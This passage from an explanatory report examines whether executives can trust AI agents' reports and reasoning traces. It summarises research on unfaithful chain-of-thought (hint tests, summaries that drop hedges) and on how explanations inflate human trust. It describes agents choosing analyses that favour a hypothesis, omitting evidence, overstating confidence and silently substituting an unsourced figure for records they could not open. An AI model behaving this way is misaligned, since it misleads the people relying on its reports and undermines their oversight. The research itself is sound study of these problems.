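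An agent can also go beyond its own results when it writes the conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. In one run, the main test the agent had set itself found no statistically significant effect. The agent acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary statistic it used, then picked a looser rule that favoured the hypothesis. In another run, it counted a result with a p-value of 0.10 as support. Because the agents were told to look for support, the runs don't show how often this happens in normal use. But someone could check all the calculations, find them correct, and still miss the overreach, because it occurs in the written conclusion, which is usually the part that reaches a leader.

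Some of the loss happens before the report is written. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the agents explored the data, then tended to report an analysis that fitted the belief they had been given. The analyses they left out may have included results that contradicted that belief, and even a careful summary of the report could not have recovered them.

The analyst could restore a missing qualification if she noticed it was gone, but a polished document gives her less reason to look. Dr. Web's *Macht KI das Hirn weich?* describes Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, a study of 9,830 conversations with Claude from January 2026. The more polished the output looked, the less often users questioned it, and their tendency to point out missing context fell by 5.2 percentage points. The drop is small, and some users may have checked the output outside the conversation, which the study couldn't measure.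 It is still a concern because the version that goes to a board is normally the most polished.

### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent may fail to find data or open a file and use a substitute instead. If it doesn't mention the failure, the report looks complete.

Suppose the agent working on the launch couldn't open the older product's cancellation records, so it used a figure from a sales presentation for the same product, which mentioned customers who "typically stay three years". The report would accurately give the older product as its source. The analyst couldn't discover the substitution by comparing the summary with the full report, because neither mentions that the agent couldn't open the cancellation records. She would have to look through the record of the agent's actions or try to open the cancellation records herself.

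She could also ask the agent to list everything it tried and failed to obtain, and what it used instead. If the list included the cancellation records, she would know to look for them before the three-year figure went any further.

Such a list still depends on the agent's account of its own work, and agents can be unreliable even when their only job is to report evidence. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a hacking incident that involved about 700 AI agents. The investigators used other agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse a huge volume of records, and these agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. For an expensive decision, the analyst should therefore check the most important source files herself and rely on the agent's list only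 for the rest.

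## Whether an AI's written reasoning shows the basis of its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may include information the report leaves out. For example, if the agent working on the launch couldn't open the cancellation records, its reasoning may include this even though the report doesn't. An executive might therefore ask for the reasoning behind a recommendation, as she would ask an analyst for working papers. How much she can rely on it depends on how the model produced it and which version she gets.

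### How a model produces its reasoning

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a language model produces before its answer. The model writes one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and each token depends on the question, the documents and the text so far. In a trace, the model typically restates the problem, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result and sometimes starts again. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives the length as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

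The trace helps because the model can use an intermediate result once it has written it down, as a person does in long division. But the answer can also depend on things that never appear in the trace. The model can still read the question while it writes the answer, so a remark in the question can affect the answer even if the trace doesn't mention it. Most of the model's work is arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and only some of it is put into words. Developers also train these models largely by rewarding correct answers, and a model can be rewarded without accurately describing how it reached its answer.

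Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer, and it is separate from correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model's answer is complete and correct but its stated reasoning didn't cause it.

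Some reasoning traces continue after the model has settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) often found this in nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In medicine, according to *A rubric landscape*, Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps from traces and found that only about a tenth of the steps affected the answer on their own. Traces can still be useful, since the nine models were fairly small and a step can matter in combination with others.

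### Traces, summaries and later explanations

An executive who asks for the AI's reasoning might receive the trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that the model wrote afterwards. For the launch, the three might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Text | Who writes it, and when | What it might contain about the three years |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model, before its answer | The cancellation records won't open. A sales presentation mentions customers who "typically stay three years". That may be optimistic, but use three for now. |
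| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model, from the trace | Took a three-year customer lifetime from material on the older product. |
| After-the-fact explanation | The model, once the answer is fixed | Three years is a reasonable estimate because the older product serves a similar market. |

The summary leaves out the failed file and the doubt. The explanation gives a reason that isn't in the trace. It may be a good reason, but it doesn't show the executive where the number came from.

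The main providers show at most a summary of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, which covers recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer models show nothing by default. OpenAI doesn't expose GPT-5.5's raw reasoning either, and provides a summary only on request. Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. Because developers control these settings, an executive whose company bought a decision-support system may see a summary only if the vendor turned it on. A company that wants the raw reasoning can use an open-weight model, such as the gpt-oss models that OpenAI covers in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

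Anthropic states that its summaries of Claude's reasoning preserve the key ideas. However, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's full reasoning on programming problems was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and that one summary gave a definite value where the reasoning had only a hedged recollection. Any summary has to be shorter, but losing the hedge is more serious because it was the only sign that the value was uncertain.

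If the executive asks a chat model "why did you assume three years?", she gets an after-the-fact explanation, even if the reply begins "I assumed". In the multi-step conversation that OpenAI describes, the system keeps each question and answer but discards the reasoning, so the model may have to reconstruct its reasons from its earlier answer.

Models also seem to have little information about their own habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. The leading models' predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that the predictions described AI assistants in general. The tests covered broad tendencies, such as flattering the user, rather than the reasons for a single answer. Still, the results give an executive little reason to believe a model's claim that it usually estimates conservatively.

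### The hint test

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they supply one and check whether it appears in the written reasoning. For example, they might ask a model which cost a company still has to pay in full when it closes a factory for a month: (A) raw materials, (B) rent, (C) packaging or (D) delivery.

1. The researcher asks the question without a hint, and the model answers B.
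2. The researcher asks again and adds, "An accounting professor believes the answer is C."
3. If the model now answers C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. If the model gives any other answer, the researcher sets the item aside.
4. The researcher reads the trace. "The professor favours C, so packaging seems right" acknowledges the hint. "Companies order packaging months ahead, so this cost continues" does not, and the researcher scores that trace as unfaithful.

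Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models questions with hints and measured how often a model that switched to the hinted answer acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning does not necessarily disclose more.

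Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts these results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates varied widely, as this selection shows:

| Model | Tested by | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
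| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice in the table, with very different rates. Young suggests the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his scoring accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two tests. The table is therefore not evidence that traces in general became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within Young's test are safer. In that test, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than their predecessors, and model size made little difference.

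The rate of acknowledgment in the traces also varied with the kind of hint. It was nearly 80% for hints about stolen answers or the grading system, but only 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The last two are closest to what a request in a company might include, such as the finance director's expectation that customers will stay three years, or last quarter's forecast.

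A second scoring method put the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%. It counted any trace that mentioned the opinion, whereas the main method counted only traces that relied on it. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but often continued as if they had reached the answer independently. An executive who finds the finance director's estimate in a trace can't tell from the mention alone how much it influenced the answer.

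Answers revealed much less than traces. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young sees this as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that a reply to a multiple-choice question has little room for anything beyond the choice itself. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of what the trace shows.

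Claude, GPT and Gemini models released since Chen and colleagues' study still switch to hinted answers, although newer Claude models do so less often when the hint is wrong. The companies withhold the reasoning traces of the newest of these models, so researchers running the hint test on them have to score summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, either the trace didn't mention it or the summarising model dropped it. Models also acknowledge correct hints less often than wrong ones, so tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, may overstate how often a trace reveals a useful clue.

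Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued plausibly each time. The rate reached 13% in one commercial model, but was only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These low figures are compatible with the hint results because the test detects only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers.

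### Whether a missing hint makes a trace false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace may omit a hint simply because it is incomplete, like any short account of a complicated process. They took traces in which three small models had omitted the hint and replaced each trace with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the traces had influenced some of the answers.

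They also ran each question many times. In 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was a hidden label or a mark beside an option.

This is a fair objection to calling every such trace false, but it helps an executive less. She will probably read one trace, and if it leaves out a critical assumption, she won't see that assumption whether the trace is false or only incomplete. The analyst can still follow up on a problem that appears in the trace, such as the cancellation records not opening, but she can't conclude that there were no problems because none appear.

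### Traces that help a model but not a reader

A trace can also contain the right information but be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, after-the-fact explanations, and short, correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. For three of the four models, training on the raw traces gave the highest accuracy.

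One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5. The raw traces scored lowest for clarity. People rated their ability to follow each step at 3.46 for the raw traces, 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's traces. The raw traces also scored highest for mental demand, at 4.65 compared with 2.87 for the summaries.

These ratings measure how clear a text seems, since the participants didn't have to find a mistake. The participants also rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the raw traces, although a summary of under 100 words has to leave things out. Readers evidently can't judge how complete a text is by how smoothly it reads. Raw traces may also be getting harder to follow. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models.

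### Reading a trace as an argument

A trace can be wrong about how the model reached its answer and still help the executive, because she mainly needs to know whether customers will stay three years. In law, *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) separates an explanation, which identifies what led to a decision, from a justification, which also gives reasons the decision is right. In science, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes a description of what a model computes from a claim about the world that comes with reasons. A reader can likewise treat a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer or as an argument for that answer, and the argument may be sound even if the trace misdescribes the process.

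Suppose the argument in the trace is that customers of the older product stayed three years on average, and the new service will attract similar customers, so they will stay about three years too. The analyst can check the first premise once she can open the cancellation records, and the executive may know the market well enough to judge the second. If both premises hold, the estimate is reasonable, even if the model took the number from a sales presentation and came up with the argument afterwards.

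Readers may be able to catch bad arguments in a model's written reasoning without understanding how the model works. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts that when researchers push a model towards a wrong answer, its reasoning will either state false premises or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from true ones. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) proposes that, in high-stakes uses, a model should state its conclusion first and then defend it in a structure that people can verify, instead of recounting how it reached that conclusion. This suits a board paper, since directors can check the defence but have no way to check whether such an account is accurate.

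The approach works only if the text contains every premise that matters, someone can check those premises, and the conclusion follows from them. Readers can sometimes notice that a premise is missing. If the trace had gone straight from the older product's customers to the new service's customers, a careful reader might have asked whether the two groups are alike. But "the survey points to 40,000 customers" seems complete even if only existing customers answered, so a reader has no reason to look for a missing premise.

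*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines completeness formally. P stands for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and I is the information that two things share. A trace is complete when:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

In other words, once someone has read the trace, reading the prompt as well would barely help them predict the answer. If the finance director's estimate was in the prompt and changed the answer, a trace that left out its influence would normally fail this test. But the test covers only information from the prompt, so a trace could pass and still omit an assumption the model learned in training, such as how long subscribers usually stay.

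A premise can also be in the text but impossible to check. If a recommendation includes the claim "Customers in this industry typically stay three years" without a source, the executive has to trust the model, so it matters again where the figure came from.

The history of an analysis also matters when the strength of the evidence depends on how the AI selected it. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents, for instance, ran 100 statistical models but reported only one. The reported argument could be sound on its own, but a reader who knew about the other 99 results might have given it much less weight.

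The analyst can look for a missing premise by giving a colleague the written argument without the recommendation and asking what he would conclude. Zaman and Srivastava similarly consider a trace detailed enough if an outsider could reproduce the model's answer from it, though they note that such a trace can still omit a hint. If a sales manager reads the case for 40,000 customers and replies that it depends on who answered the survey, he has found the missing premise. Another AI model is a poorer choice of reader because it may make the same assumption without mentioning it.

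## Short summaries compared with full reasoning

An executive could read the case for the launch as a half-page summary or as the full reasoning behind it. The summary takes two minutes, but the model that wrote it may have dropped the assumption that decides the matter, such as how long customers stay. The full reasoning is more likely to include that assumption, perhaps as one line among several hundred. She can question it only if the text contains it and she notices it there:

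chance of catching the assumption = chance that the text contains it × chance that she notices it there

Suppose 30% of summaries contain the critical assumption and a leader notices it in 80% of those. She then catches it 24% of the time. If 80% of full traces contain it but she notices it in only 30% of those, she again catches it 24% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why shortening a trace may not help, because the assumption becomes easier to notice but less likely to be included.

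Length may also affect how carefully a leader checks an argument. A long one seems thorough, and someone who finds it convincing has less reason to search it for gaps.

People who use web-browsing agents already face this trade-off. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that displays its plan, every action, screenshots and short summaries as it works. The participants found this record wordy and repetitive, and still missed small errors that mattered. When they asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers concluded that a list detailed enough to reveal the errors is too long to read comfortably, while a summary of the overall process can hide a mistake in one step. In later rounds,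 people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning changes how well people use their own information. They asked 752 people, about six in ten of whom had some hiring experience, to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula based on all three determined who was a good hire. Personality fit counted most, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a good hire by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

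The participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the last 20, they also saw personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

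One group saw the recommendation without any reasoning. The other two first read a brief or an extensive version of the AI's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the personality score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

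People who saw reasoning sided with the AI more often, even when they had the most important fact, a personality score, and knew that the AI lacked it. The difference on the last 20 candidates was about four percentage points, or less than one extra candidate per person. The effect was modest but statistically clear, and it went in the wrong direction, because the researchers had set up the formula so that people with the score would be more accurate than the AI.

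The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Each gain is a group's accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus its accuracy on the first 20, so a group that starts higher will show a smaller gain even if it finishes level with the others. Reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, when the AI knew as much as the participants did, so some of the gap between 18.2 and 15.0 may reflect that better start. The agreement figures don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence.

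Brief and extensive reasoning had almost the same effect on agreement, but the extensive text was not a raw trace. The original reasoning, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was too long for participants to read in a reasonable time, so the researchers had a model rewrite it as three reasons for the final decision, in the style of someone thinking aloud. The result therefore doesn't establish that a summary persuades people as much as a full trace does.

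In one example, the AI rejects a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text, about 60 words long, notes that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a better education. The extensive text, about 175 words long, adds that the company had hired people with so little education only when they scored 5 for experience, and that this candidate resembled others it had rejected.

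Neither version mentions that, in the ten past decisions, the company hired one candidate and rejected another with identical scores for education and experience. This suggested that something besides those two scores mattered. The AI might have dwelt on this in a raw trace, and a participant who read about it might have trusted the AI less. The experiment therefore compares one supporting reason with three, but doesn't test how the doubts and false starts in a real trace would affect participants.

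A chief executive who has heard that a partner firm is looking for a buyer is in a similar position to these participants. Making up her mind before she reads the AI's reasoning may not protect her judgement. The participants did this for every candidate, and the reasoning still swayed some of them.

### Five formats and half the answers wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) directly compared a full reasoning trace with a summary. The study used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and its participants had finished high school. These readers can usually follow an explanation of the problems but can't solve them, much as a director can follow a market analysis but not redo it.

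Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five formats:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, in under 250 words
- the answer with an after-the-fact explanation of why it was right
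- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons it might be right and reasons it might be wrong

Their main measure was false trust, the share of the answers a reader judged correct that are in fact wrong:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Readers of two-sided explanations judged 110 answers correct, but 45 of those were wrong, a false trust rate of 40.9%. Readers of full traces judged 129 correct, but 54 of those were wrong, a rate of 41.9%. Someone who flipped a coin for each answer would have a false trust rate of about 50%, because half the answers were wrong.

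| Format | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

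Accuracy here is the share of all judgements that were correct. The paper's main text gives slightly different accuracy figures for some formats, but the figures used here are consistent with its other percentages.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers of full traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw the answer alone, and accepted right answers much more often. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion well that traces persuade readers without informing them. The answer alone also had the highest false trust of the five formats, although the paper states that traces and after-the-fact explanations raised false trust above that level. The conclusion fits after-the-fact explanations a little better, since their readers accepted both right and wrong answers more often.

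The researchers also claim that only two-sided explanations really helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but the statistical test found no difference in accuracy between these and full traces (p = 0.933). Readers of two-sided explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of traces, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139). If they had accepted two more wrong answers, their false trust would have been slightly higher than that of the trace readers.

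Two comparisons favour the two-sided format. Its readers were more accurate than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of after-the-fact explanations (p = 0.017). But these are two of 15 comparisons, and a simpler calculation puts the change in accuracy between a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 17. The format is worth testing further, but 25 people per group are too few to establish that it works.

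Even if the differences are real, their value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and readers accept each kind at the rates in the table. Readers of two-sided explanations would accept about 7 fewer wrong answers than readers of full traces, but they would also reject about 66 more right ones. A board deciding on a $10 million launch might be willing to turn down nine good proposals to avoid one bad one, but the same caution would reject too many good proposals in routine decisions. Readers would probably behave differently with an AI that was nearly always right, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

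People who read the full trace were three points more accurate than people who read its summary, but the groups were so small that this is close to no evidence that the trace works better. The summary may also have been worse than it needed to be. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to highlight "key events and outcomes", so it may have left out the model's doubts or assumptions. A summary written to expose assumptions might do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

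Readers' ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether it had helped them. People who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Either way, a company that asks its executives which format they like could end up choosing the one they question least.

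### Why a missing step is hard to notice

An exam answer is either right or wrong. An assumption that never made it into the text is a different kind of problem, and Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, come closest to testing it. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some people read sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had introduced one flaw:

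- An omission removed a step that the conclusion depended on, and smoothed over the gap so that the text still read well.
- A contradiction made one step conflict with another.
- A hallucination added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

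| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Readers who missed the error and still relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who reported no error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5 out of 7. An appendix to the paper gives higher rates for omissions, between 35% and 42%, under what seems to be the same definition. The exact rate for omissions is therefore uncertain, but it is the highest in both versions.

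More people relied on the AI when its reasoning contained an omission than when it contained a contradiction, because many more people missed the omissions. Of the readers who missed a flaw, a little under half relied on the AI, whichever kind of flaw it was. They also trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking the source. To catch an omission, she has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it is missing. Suppose a market analysis contains this argument: "No other company offers this service. None will launch one in the next three years. We can therefore hold our price." Without the middle sentence, the argument still reads smoothly, and many readers would supply the missing step without asking whether it was true.

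That middle sentence is an assumption, and quite possibly a critical one. A model that shortens a report removes sentences and joins up the rest, much as the researchers did to create an omission. The experiment therefore suggests that a leader who reads a summary will often not notice a missing assumption, even if she is looking for mistakes. The researchers asked participants outright whether the reasoning contained an error, so the detection rate would probably be even lower in ordinary reading.

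The evidence is limited because moral judgements about pictures are very different from sales forecasts, and some readers may have seen the missing step but thought it too obvious to state. An executive who knows her market might also notice a gap in the reasoning about competitors that an outsider would miss.

Across all the texts, readers were also more likely to report an error when the wording was hedged (50.4%) than when it was confident (40.5%), although tone hardly changed how much they agreed with the AI or trusted it. A summary that turns "perhaps three years" into "three years" could therefore make readers less likely to look for other problems.

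Park and colleagues also tried AI models as checkers, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. A model caught 31% of the omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error. It caught 79%, with no more false alarms, when the prompt defined the three kinds of flaw. When told to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound texts. For an expensive decision, an analyst could reasonably accept that many false alarms, because dismissing one may take only a minute. But the researchers had created these omissions by cutting steps out of complete arguments, and an assumption that an AI never stated in the first place could be harder to find.

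### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the effect of explanation length more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In one experiment, 179 people estimated how likely it was that an AI had answered a question correctly. Some saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or just a sentence of about nine words stating the AI's confidence.

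People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The extra confidence wasn't justified. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants trusted the right one more 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the nine-word sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

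The nine words could be useful if they were accurate. The researchers looked separately at cases in which the AI's stated certainty matched its internal estimate, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when the estimate was low. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the launch, saying plainly that nobody knows how long customers will stay may help the executive more than another paragraph about why three years is reasonable.

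A short, neutral explanation can be enough to increase trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all of similar length. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. Much of the increase seemed to come from cases in which the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

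Explanations can also make people less careful with material they could check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI's explanation of its answer relied on the AI more and caught fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document.

Explanations sometimes help a great deal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% correctly, while those who saw its explanation answered 72.5% correctly, better than the AI's own score of 60%. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation still answered correctly less than half the time.

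The difference is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test each step of the explanation against the question. Some steps in a business recommendation can be checked the same way. The executive can check the multiplication in the launch forecast from the page alone, but not the three years, because the evidence for that figure is in the cancellation records. An explanation is therefore most useful for the parts of an analysis that a leader could have checked anyway, and her confidence in those parts may make her more confident in assumptions she can't check.

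### Length in the laboratory and in a board paper

Most of the texts in these experiments would count as short in a company. The extensive reasoning in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment was under 200 words in the published example, and the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used were even shorter. A one-page board summary is longer than either. Only the 25 people who read full traces in the exam experiment saw anything close to the length of real AI reasoning.

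Within this narrow range, extra length has no consistent effect. It raised confidence in the experiment with nine-word and hundred-word explanations but hardly changed agreement in the hiring experiment. Participants in the hiring experiment may have been harder to persuade because they had already made their own decisions, and agreement is a cruder measure than a confidence rating. It is also possible that most of the persuasion happens in the first few sentences. Content can matter more than length. In the exam experiment, readers accepted fewer answers when they saw two-sided explanations, even though these could be twice as long as the one-sided ones.

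One experiment suggests that people catch errors best in AI answers of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, each between 42 and 150 words long. The professionals caught an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. But only seven answers were wrong, an average of two or three at each length, and each came from a different question. A single easy question could therefore have produced the advantage for medium length. The wrong answers also had conclusions that contradicted the reasoning above them. A reader could find such an error by comparing the two, but couldn't find a missing assumption that way.

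Better organisation doesn't reliably help people find errors either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six ways of laying out an AI's reasoning. People preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. They also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often in the formats they preferred. The texts averaged about four steps, so a plain sequence might lose its advantage when the reasoning has hundreds.

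None of these experiments compared how decision-makers used a summary and a raw trace of the same business analysis when only the trace included a critical assumption. Such a test would show how many readers found the assumption, how long they took, and whether they changed their decision. It would also need two summaries of equal length, only one of which included the assumption, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Until someone runs this test, leaders have better grounds for specifying what a summary must contain than for setting its length. The required content should start with the critical assumptions and how well the evidence supports each one.

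## Assumption lists, what-if tables and break-even points

An assumption list gives each assumption behind a recommendation its own row, with enough detail for a reader to question it. For the launch, it might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Assumption | Source | Confidence | What would show it false | Effect on the recommendation | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers will stay three years, as they seem to have done with the older product | A sales presentation | Low | The older product's cancellation records show a shorter stay | Below 2.5 years, do not launch | Head of customer service |
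| 40,000 people will buy, because that many said they were interested | A survey | Low | Advance orders fall well short | Below about 33,333 customers, do not launch | Head of sales |
| The partner firm will keep to the contract that sets the $100 margin | The signed contract | High | The partner changes hands or asks to reopen the terms | Below $83.33, do not launch | Finance director |
| The only alternative to a full launch is no launch | Nobody examined this | Unknown | A costing shows that a trial in one city is worthwhile | Could change to a trial | Chief executive |

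A chief executive who has heard that the partner is looking for a buyer can now see which row this affects. She can also see that the evidence for the three years is a sales presentation.

### Where the columns come from

Managers and military planners made lists like this long before language models existed. Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed a method for arguing about the assumptions behind a company's plans. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* sets it out in five phases. The company forms groups of six to eight people who get on well, and gives each group a different option or point of view to start from. Each group lists its assumptions and asks whether it would matter if the opposite of each were true. It drops those that wouldn't matter and places the rest on a grid by importance and certainty. The groups then debate their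 grids, and any assumption they can't agree on becomes a question for further research.

In *Assumptional Analysis*, Kilmann calls the important but uncertain part of the grid the "critical region" and observes that people arguing for a plan often keep it out of sight. To find these assumptions, he has people list everyone with a stake in the plan and write down what would have to be true of each for the plan to work, however ridiculous it looks. For the launch, one entry might be that every competitor will stay out of the market for three years. An AI can follow the same steps to list the assumptions behind its own recommendation, but it has no rival group to challenge the result.

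The column for what would show an assumption false draws mainly on work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) told planners to define "signposts", events or thresholds that clearly indicate an assumption is becoming more or less safe. A signpost is most useful if it can appear before the company spends the money. The company can check the cancellation records this week. It can also track monthly cancellations after the launch, but by then it will have spent the $10 million.

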